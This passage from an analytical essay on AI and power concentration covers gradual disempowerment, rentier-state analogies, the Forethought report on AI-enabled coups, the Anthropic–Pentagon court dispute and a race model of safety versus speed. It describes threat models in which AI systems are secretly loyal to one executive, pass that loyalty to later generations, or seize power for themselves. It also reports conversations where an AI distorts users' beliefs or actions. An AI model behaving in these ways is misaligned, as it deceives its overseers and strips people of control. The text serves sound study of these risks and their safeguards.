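| Total revenue | 100 | 200 |
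| Loss if a tenth of workers strike for the year | 8 (8%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Loss if AI companies move a tenth of their profits abroad | 0 | 17 (8.5%) |

Before the change, a government that cared only about revenue would grant the strikers any demand costing less than $8 billion. Afterwards it would offer them no more than $1 billion. The AI companies now have roughly the bargaining power the workers used to have.

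The government also has less reason to invest in people. Suppose better schools cost $3 billion a year and raise wages by 5%. Before the change, they bring in an extra $4 billion a year in tax, which more than covers their cost. Afterwards, they bring in only $0.5 billion.

Real governments care about more than revenue, and this one could afford to treat its citizens twice as well as before. Voters could still remove it. But people's welfare would now depend on votes and goodwill, because the government would have almost no financial reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that votes would matter less too, as politicians relied on AI to recommend, draft and interpret laws. An automated security service might also foresee and prevent the protests that governments now have to take seriously.

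### The intelligence curse

Some governments already get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work, usually oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe two decades of scholarship that links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that AI would give governments and large companies stronger versions of the same incentives. An oil state still needs some people to run the wells and staff the ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A state that got its revenue from AI might not need people for such work or have a reason to develop other industries.

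Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the imaginary country above, AI profits supply 85%.

Norway is also the best-known exception to the curse, often held up as a country with high growth and low inequality despite its vast natural resources (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011). In *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) found that natural wealth lowers national income where institutions favour people who grab it, and raises income where they favour people who produce. Norway had a stable democracy and honest officials long before it found oil. Its oil fund now holds more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen.

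Rulers may also share wealth because they fear revolt. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have earned similar amounts per person from natural resources, and each had a single autocratic ruler for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. One explanation is that the Gulf monarchs faced credible threats of revolt and bought support with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones. They accept Norway's success but think few countries have institutions good enough to repeat it.

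The comparison has other weaknesses. Slow growth is a large part of the resource curse, while AI would probably make economies grow faster, so only the political part of the curse carries over. Norway's example doesn't show whether a country with advanced AI could avoid that part, because about 70% of Norway's revenue comes from sources other than oil and its government still needs nurses, engineers and soldiers. No rentier state has been able to do without people altogether. Norway does suggest that a country should build good institutions before the money arrives, while its citizens still have the power to insist on them.

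One commenter on the essays found the scenario implausible because it seems to assume that AI will become able to do every job without becoming dangerous. If AI can run every company, it can run the ones that make weapons. This is a fair objection to any story of slow decline, which requires a period, probably of years, in which AI does most of the work but doesn't seize control. If that period is very short, Bostrom's problem will arrive first.

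### How one loss leads to another

The economy, the state and culture influence one another, and people usually expect this to keep each in check. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same influence can also spread harm. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. An AI industry that had replaced most workers would have far more money to spend on such influence, and its customers and employees would have less power to object.

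Even a sensible remedy can move the problem somewhere else. Suppose the government in the table taxes AI profits and pays everyone a basic income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now rely for their income on a government that hardly needs them. If the government also restricts manipulative AI content to protect them, it gains power over what they may read and say. Citizens could demand more direct votes to control the government, but its decisions would then depend more on public opinion, which AI might be shaping by this stage.

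The remedies are still useful. A basic income can keep people from going hungry, and a trustworthy government could pay one for centuries. But each remedy works only while people still control some other part of society, so applying them all late is riskier than applying a few early.

### Harms that build up until a shock

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy may go on booming while people lose their place in it. The collapse starts with local disturbances, which spread through connected economic, political and military systems. Feedback then amplifies them until the whole system passes a threshold.

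Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated evidence has made it almost impossible for the public to agree on facts. Criminals hack household devices, even refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might survive any one of these problems, but each makes the others harder to deal with.

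Chin offers the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. Traders had spent years automating the market when one very large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms. US shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and then recovered, all in less than half an hour. The crash is good evidence that gradual change can end in a sudden failure, but since prices recovered so quickly, it isn't evidence that the failure would be permanent.

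Whether harms build up depends on how quickly people repair them. Suppose a society can absorb shocks of up to 100 units, but each year AI removes 8 units of this capacity and repairs restore 5. In the first year, a shock of 40 does no lasting damage. After 21 years, capacity has fallen to 37, and the same shock brings the society down. But if people notice the decline and increase their repairs to 8 units a year, capacity stops falling. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but draws the overall trend as a steady loss of resilience.

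### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that both accounts underestimate how people would respond and present them mostly as onlookers. He objects that the accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. They leave out feedback that slows a process down, as when damage provokes resistance that limits the damage.

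Past resistance to new machines is a reason to expect workers to resist AI. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

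Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe about a technology, true or not. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they will withdraw their money and it will fail. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take every job could produce strikes, new parties and strict laws before AI can take most of them. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that is caused by the expectation of a technological leap and is large enough to redirect the technology.

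The response would also differ from place to place and from person to person. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection, China's government controls both companies and public debate, and the United States regulates AI lightly. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and defend them, while others will resent being told what to do by a machine. Jedlička therefore expects many different paths, some of them violent, and doubts that the whole world would move smoothly into the same condition.

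Kulveit and colleagues are a little less fatalistic than this suggests. They propose taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of important decisions, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They also explain why such measures might fail. Companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them, and a country that holds back may fall behind others. They concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. These are reasons to expect resistance to be difficult, but they don't show that it would be absent or weak, so Jedlička's main complaint stands.

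But resistance may fail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past societies may have escaped their traps partly by luck. Timing probably matters most. A strike hurts an employer only while the employer needs the strikers, and in the example of the changing tax base, the cost of a strike to the government fell from $8 billion to $1 billion. People who resist early therefore have a much better chance of succeeding. This makes early warnings valuable, and if Jedlička is right about the power of expectations, a paper like *Gradual Disempowerment* could help prevent the outcome it describes.

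### If people still own the machines

Another objection is that people who own obedient AI systems would not lose control. They would live on dividends instead of wages, and their AI systems would bargain on their behalf and warn them if they were losing influence. Christiano made a similar point about the shareholders in Critch's scenario.

Ownership has not always kept people in power when an economy changed quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose landowners and industrialists each start with half of a country's wealth, and that land gains 1% a year in value while industry gains 5%. After 50 years the landowners are 64% richer, but their share of the total has fallen to an eighth. Owners could avoid this by investing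 in the fastest-growing businesses, provided that those businesses sell shares and that the state, which would no longer have much need of small investors, still protects them by law.

The other reply is that an owner can't solve some problems alone. One of the paper's co-authors argued in an online discussion that even giving every person a perfectly loyal AI might not be enough. If several states in an arms race each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might invent more elaborate threats. The co-author compared people to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, and a few own shares. But as the city grows, the forest becomes too expensive to keep, and the monkeys eventually have to sell it and spend the proceeds on rent.

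The same co-author admitted being unsure whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes more intelligent. The dispute depends largely on that question, and neither side has much evidence. Loyal AI could reduce some common causes of failed agreements, such as ignorance and poor communication, but it wouldn't remove conflicts of interest.

The objection is strongest for people who own a great deal. Most other people's main asset is their ability to work, and loyal AI won't help them much if they can't afford to own any. If only the large owners kept control, most people would have lost their power even though humanity as a whole had not. Power would then be concentrated even if nobody had set out to seize it. Much therefore depends on whether ordinary people acquire a share of the machines before their wages fall.

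### Evidence from work and conversation

Employment figures so far give mixed evidence on whether AI is already making workers unnecessary. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

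These results fit an early stage of the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but they also fit an ordinary technological change that hurts beginners. None comes close to showing that economies no longer need workers. Employment is an incomplete measure, because people could keep their jobs while AI took over the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.

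There is more direct evidence about individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for three ways in which a conversation might weaken someone's control of their own life:

- Reality distortion could give the user false beliefs, for example if the AI confirms a delusion.
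- Value judgement distortion could replace the user's values, for example if the user lets the AI decide who is a good person.
- Action distortion could make the user act against their own values, for example by letting the AI write every message to a partner.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human rater's.

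Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

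These figures measure the potential for harm. Users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one in 0.048% of conversations, and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". No conversation visibly showed a user taking on the AI's values. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret taking advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

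The study covers one company's product and can't track people across conversations. It also doesn't measure the loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because a person can have accurate beliefs and act on their own values but still have no influence over the economy or the state. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two problems are connected through work. Before people compete against AI working alone, they will compete against teams of people and AI. If the most successful teams are those in which people leave the judgement to the AI, important work will gradually reflect human values less.

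Two further results make that possibility harder to dismiss. In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Users also rated these cases more favourably than the average conversation. Training models on such ratings could encourage the behaviour, much as Christiano feared. The ratings may also mean that many people like having someone else decide, which better training would not change.

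## AI-enabled coups: a small group takes control

In gradual disempowerment, people lose power without anyone seizing it. But an institution that no longer needs people's cooperation is also easier for its leader to misuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the projects building the most capable AI.

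The argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at planning, weapons research, hacking and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was far from this capable when the report appeared in April 2025, but many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

### Orders that people can refuse

Anyone planning a coup depends on people who can refuse orders, just as a dictator depends on police who can. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

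Suppose a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 95% chance of joining in and keeping quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 will is only about 8%. For a plot that needs five officers, it is 77%. In practice, officers watch what the others are doing, so plotters try to make their success look inevitable. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. The need for willing people is therefore a valuable but imperfect check on power.

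AI could weaken or strengthen this check, depending on whom the system obeys, because copies of the same system tend to make the same decision. Each of a general's 10,000 soldiers can decide separately whether to follow an order, but 10,000 robots running the same software would tend to obey or refuse together. If the software reliably refused unlawful orders, every robot would refuse at once, which is more than anyone can expect of a human army.

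### Loyalty to a leader, with no plot required

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. The report doesn't expect systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because many people would insist that government and military AI obey the law. But leaders would have everyday reasons to push for obedience, even if they had no thought of seizing power. Three of the report's scenarios show how this might happen:

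- An AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for stricter ethical limits, but managers reject them because they would slow the work down.
- An army buys robot soldiers in a hurry while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state is the lawful commander-in-chief and wants the robots to follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both him and the law, but never settle which comes first.
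- A popular president fills the civil service with AI that gives priority to presidential directives and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts allow it.

Each leader asks for something that sounds reasonable and ends up with a workforce that might later obey an unlawful order. The trap is a default in the sense that ordinary incentives are enough to give leaders the means for a coup, although someone still has to decide to use them.

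Most leaders who could use AI to seize control might never do so. But if each new leader has a 5% chance of doing it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten successive leaders will. Forethought also suspects that many people who would never work towards a coup might take an easy opportunity to stage one.

Even developers who want to prevent AI-enabled coups would struggle to write rules for which orders an AI should obey. An AI soldier is dangerous if it obeys every order, and also if it decides for itself which ones to obey. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and the AI may lack the information to judge between them. A war or a pandemic would leave less time to settle such questions.

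### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks that executives of leading AI projects are the most likely to create one. In 2025, doing this unnoticed would have been very hard, because it would have taken a lot of technical work and the resulting deception would have been crude. If AI took over building AI, an executive might need no human help. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty to the next, long before an army or a ministry tested the final product.

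Detection methods will improve too, so secret loyalties won't necessarily become harder to find. Much depends on whether outside auditors have AI as capable as the company's own and can see how the company trained its systems. If one project is far ahead of everyone else, it may be the only one able to inspect its own work.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable AI. The number of leading projects may shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development, or as governments merge projects for security. Within each project, fewer people may be able to use the best systems. A company has good reason to keep a powerful hacking system from the public, and perhaps from most of its staff, because criminals could misuse it. But its chief executive may be able to demand an exemption, and could then use the system against the public.

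One of Forethought's fictional scenarios combines all three factors. Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence and gradually replaces its researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he has all future systems made secretly loyal to himself. The army adopts these systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves uses them to take power and promises a more rational government. The story shows how someone could see each step as a way to prevent something worse, though it isn't evidence that such a coup is likely.

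A head of state could take over without military force by using cheap AI officials to watch opponents and enforce the law selectively against them, while elections continued. Many governments already have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and AI could do the work instead.

### Why solving alignment is not enough

Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which is dangerous because it doesn't do what its owner wants, an AI used in a coup may do exactly what its controller wants, at everyone else's expense. Solving the technical problem of alignment therefore doesn't settle the political question of whose wishes the system should follow.

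Forethought argues that a coup is a risk whether or not alignment succeeds. A would-be dictator would hesitate to rely on obviously unreliable AI systems for a coup. If the systems were unreliable but seemed loyal, a coup might succeed until they seized power for themselves. If they were truly loyal, the dictator would not have that worry and armies would probably adopt them more readily, so in this respect solving alignment could make the trap more dangerous.

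Alignment is still worth solving, even if solving it raises the risk that a small group seizes control. Suppose there is a 60% chance of catastrophe if alignment fails, and a 20% chance of a seizure if it succeeds. If researchers raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, the risk of a seizure rises from 10% to 18%, but the combined risk falls from 40% to 24%. Most of the remaining risk is of a seizure, which alignment research can't fix.

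Loyal AI could also keep a ruler in power after a coup. Dictators have always had to keep their generals and police chiefs content, but a ruler with loyal AI could replace even close allies with machines. If the AI kept pursuing the ruler's goals, it could lock in the ruler's values.

### The safeguards and who could remove them

Forethought recommends setting rules about what AI may do, enforcing them with technical measures, and spreading power among people who can stop one another. But nearly every safeguard depends on someone who might later want to remove it.

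| Safeguard | What it should prevent | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup | Open loyalty to one leader | The developer's executives, or a government that demands other rules |
| Independent audits of models and how developers trained them | Secret loyalties | Executives who restrict the auditors' access |
| Security checks that apply even to top executives | One insider altering a system alone | The same executives, especially if the checks slow down work |
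| Several suppliers of military AI, and no one person in command of too much of it | A coup using the army's own machines | A head of state, especially in wartime |
| Sharing powerful AI with legislators, auditors and other trusted groups | Exclusive access | A company or government that pleads security |
| Contracts that limit what a government may do with AI | Abuse by officials | The government, by finding another supplier |

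The safeguards could still help. A leader who removes one may meet resistance from others who benefit from it, and will find it harder to justify removing a safeguard that has few drawbacks. Even a modest obstacle may deter people who would seize power only if it were easy. Forethought also hopes for a broad early agreement, while nobody knows who will be able to seize power and almost everyone has reason to fear that it will be someone else.

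If AI must follow the law, someone has to interpret the law. Developers could train AI to accept a committee's rulings, but if every soldier and official were an AI trained this way, the committee could rule the country. This danger is relevant to the scenario *AI 2027*, which gives an oversight committee great power. Today's supreme courts can't take over in this way, because human soldiers would probably ignore a court that gave itself a president's powers.

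Sharing a dangerous system more widely also makes it more likely that a criminal or foreign spy will gain access to it. Forethought would therefore share the most dangerous abilities only with several trusted groups that watch one another, and release the safer ones to the public. It is also wary of merging all AI development into one national project. A merger might improve security and end a race between companies, but it would leave no rival able to check the project's systems.

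In a December 2025 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar added that narrow safeguards could backfire by moving the risk from one group to another. For example, audits that stop a company from hiding loyalties in military AI do nothing about a president who demands loyalty openly. She leans towards measures that help in many situations, such as public fact-checking tools and access to the best AI for legislators, judges and investigative journalists.

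### Torges's estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. Control means they can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and no one can remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI reliably does what its controllers intend. It excludes cases where power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it.

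The two assumptions greatly affect the overall estimate. Someone who thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of succeeding if it does, would get about 9%. That figure excludes coups in which the AI eventually betrays the plotters.

Torges divided the risk into routes according to who takes power: the leader of the most advanced autocracy, the leader of the most advanced democracy, the head of an AI company, or some coalition of these. Torges gave each route a range of probabilities and added the midpoints to get the total. For example, the chance that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and its leader ends up in control is 2–10%, which adds 6 percentage points. The probabilities can be added because only one group can end up in control.

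Taking the middle of such a wide range is harder to justify. The midpoint of 2 and 10 is 6, but their geometric mean, which is the midpoint in terms of ratios, is about 4.5. If every range had the same ratio between its ends and Torges had used geometric means, the total would have been about 17%. Torges acknowledges that the original estimate could reasonably be a few points lower, and that including less likely routes might raise it to about 25%.

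The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking its rivals and a partnership between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader total about 8%, because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. The other routes total about 15 percentage points, or roughly two-thirds of the overall figure. A partnership with the head of government removes the company's main obstacle, because the person best placed to stop the company is helping it.

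To rule the world, a group that seizes one country would usually need that country to dominate the rest. Torges puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage over all the others at 70%, and uses this figure for almost every route. The exception is a deal between the leaders of the most powerful states, who would not need to defeat each other. If the total were proportional to this figure, using 35% instead would lower the total to about 12%, and using 100% would raise it to about 33%.

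A simple model helped to set the ranges, but its inputs were also what Torges calls gut estimates. The model can make these estimates consistent with each other but not accurate, and no similar event exists to check them against. The 23% figure is best read as one informed person's opinion. The more useful result is that governments account for more of the risk than companies, although this also depends on judgements about how well governments can restrain companies.

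### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic went to court over who sets limits on military AI. The dispute tested one of Forethought's safeguards, the contract that limits what a government may do, though the dispute was not about a coup.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the start of a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. In late 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply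 chain risk, or might use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Formal designations followed in March under two laws.

The government mainly argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. A senior official said that the company had suggested the department call for permission whenever it wanted an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a real operation. Government lawyers also argued that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate (Fortune, 2026). In the America First Policy Institute statement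 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to stay within the law is a weak limit on surveillance. Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, offered to help it move to another supplier, and said it had no objection to the operation in question. The company also showed that it could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had it.

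The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the law counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of a product by any person, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
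| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a danger. The day after the formal decision, a senior official wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin held that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for its criticism.

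The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But it held that good intentions were irrelevant under the broader one. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't use old versions forever. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority also worried that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an important operation to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

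Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

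Forethought had argued that a government can't change the terms of its AI contracts on its own. The department couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, but Hegseth said it had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A contract therefore restrains a government only if every capable supplier insists on similar limits. Competition between suppliers protects the public from any one company, but here it made the contract's limits easier to escape.

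The government's worry is also relevant to coups, because a company that could decide which operations its AI supports would have military power that no voter gave it. Legislation would address both complaints better than a contract, because it would bind every supplier and neither a company nor a defence secretary could change it alone.

Anthropic's two restrictions were only contract terms, which would do little to deter someone planning a coup. Training a model to refuse unlawful orders would be a stronger safeguard, but closer to what the appeals court feared. If the model wrongly refused just one lawful order in 10,000, an army that issued a million lawful orders would face 100 refusals, perhaps some in battle. Generals will accept such a model only if the error rate is very low or if they take the danger of a coup seriously.

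### Could rivals and governments prevent it?

If powerful AI spreads quickly, no small group will have much of an advantage. Rival companies could expose each other's hidden loyalties, opposition parties would have strategists as good as the president's, and AI could help defenders repair the weaknesses that attackers look for. Forethought accepts that a small group would find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same abilities, so the objection is strong if powerful AI does spread quickly.

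The most dangerous AI abilities may spread more slowly than the rest. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a programme to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, and it briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use it. Several organisations gained access, which resembles the limited sharing that Forethought recommends. The case also shows that a company can have a powerful system for some time before the public does. During an intelligence explosion, even a few months' delay could matter a great deal.

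Groups with access to the same model can also have unequal power, because some can run more copies of it. If a government can run ten million copies and a newspaper can afford a thousand, the newspaper gets the same quality of advice but has one ten-thousandth of the labour. A thousand copies might still be enough to uncover a plot, because exposing a secret takes less work than running a country, but they would not be enough to stop an army.

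Governments can restrain companies, and Torges's low figure for companies acting alone reflects this. But a state strong enough to restrain every AI company gives its leader dangerous power. The legislature, courts and civil service then have to restrain the leader, and the loyal AI workforce that Forethought describes would weaken the civil service first.

Almost everyone would lose from such a takeover, including most of today's elites, so they might unite to stop it. Hadshar told Qureshi that this was the strongest objection to her view, but gave several reasons why resistance might still fail. Events could move faster than courts and parliaments. People might mistake a permanent seizure of power for ordinary corruption, or be preoccupied with a war or mass unemployment. Some elites might also stop resisting in return for a share of enormous new wealth. These reasons are plausible, but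 none is certain to apply. A widely feared coup is also harder to carry out because, as Jedlička points out, people react to what they expect.

### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, James O'Sullivan (2025) argues that talk of superintelligence already helps the people in power. O'Sullivan observes that the loudest warnings come from executives building the systems they warn about. By presenting themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, they make a case for huge investment, little regulation and keeping decisions in a few hands. Meanwhile, the public hears less about workers under algorithmic surveillance or people in neighbourhoods targeted by automated weapons.

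This is a good reason to distrust an executive who says that AI is too dangerous for anyone else to control. Forethought has a similar concern and expects leaders to cite security when they demand exclusive access. People could also use warnings about coups as an excuse for secrecy, or for one national project under a single trusted director, which is how Reeves began.

But a warning can serve someone's interests and still be true, so O'Sullivan's charge doesn't show the danger is imaginary. The charge also fits some proposals much better than others. Executives gain little from outside audits, whistleblower protections and security checks that apply to themselves, all of which Forethought recommends. Work on O'Sullivan's present-day examples also competes less with work on preventing coups than the essay implies. A government that can watch its citizens cheaply already needs fewer willing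 police officers, so legal limits on surveillance would protect people now and make a later seizure of power harder.

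## The race between developers and the 2026 calls to slow down

In Critch's scenario, ordinary companies automate because their rivals do. Companies that build AI face similar pressure, but the winner might also gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a company can get ahead by spending less time on safety. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the industry was moving too fast, and their companies then kept releasing more powerful models. This is the closest thing so far to a test of whether people who see a trap can get out of it.

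### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

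Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With no enmity (e = 0), a team values a rival's success as much as its own, while with full enmity (e = 1), it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and one leads by 0.2. The leader would like to be as safe as it can, because it expects to win and doesn't want a disaster. But every precaution it takes gives the follower an opening. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower on average. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2, which is worth about s − 0.2. Overtaking does not pay as long as

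s − 0.2 ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ 0.2 / e

With full enmity, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With enmity of 0.5, it can choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower would overtake it, because the follower would get nearly 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.25 by waiting.

So the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity. People who want the most careful company to stay well ahead are relying on the lead, while people who want rivals to reach an agreement hope to reduce the enmity or change the rules of the race. Much of the argument in 2026 was between these two groups.

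### More teams and more information

The next table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, for a race in which each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
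| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the leader is more likely to have someone close behind. The one exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Then only the weak teams cut corners, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. If capabilities range from 0 to 6 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

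Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress. A team that doesn't know where it stands might win without cutting corners, so cutting them could make its own AI more dangerous for no gain. A team that knows it is behind has less to lose, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to hurry. AI companies publish test scores with every new model, so everyone has a fair idea of who is ahead.

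Companies could still tell one another about their precautions, as they would need to do to make a pact, because the harmful information in the model is about capability. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. They recommend merging teams, which would help in most versions of the model. But merging could leave nobody able to check the one remaining project, as Forethought warned in connection with coups.

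The model shows how teams that would all prefer safety can end up with very little of it. It can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, because nobody knows what numbers to put in. It also assumes that the first powerful AI decides the outcome and that each team's capability is fixed, when real companies spend billions trying to increase theirs.

### A dilemma, or a problem of trust

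The AI race might be an assurance game, in which each company would gladly slow down if it were sure the others would. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma instead. The two games differ in how a company ranks the outcomes, with higher numbers being better.

| What a company gets | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
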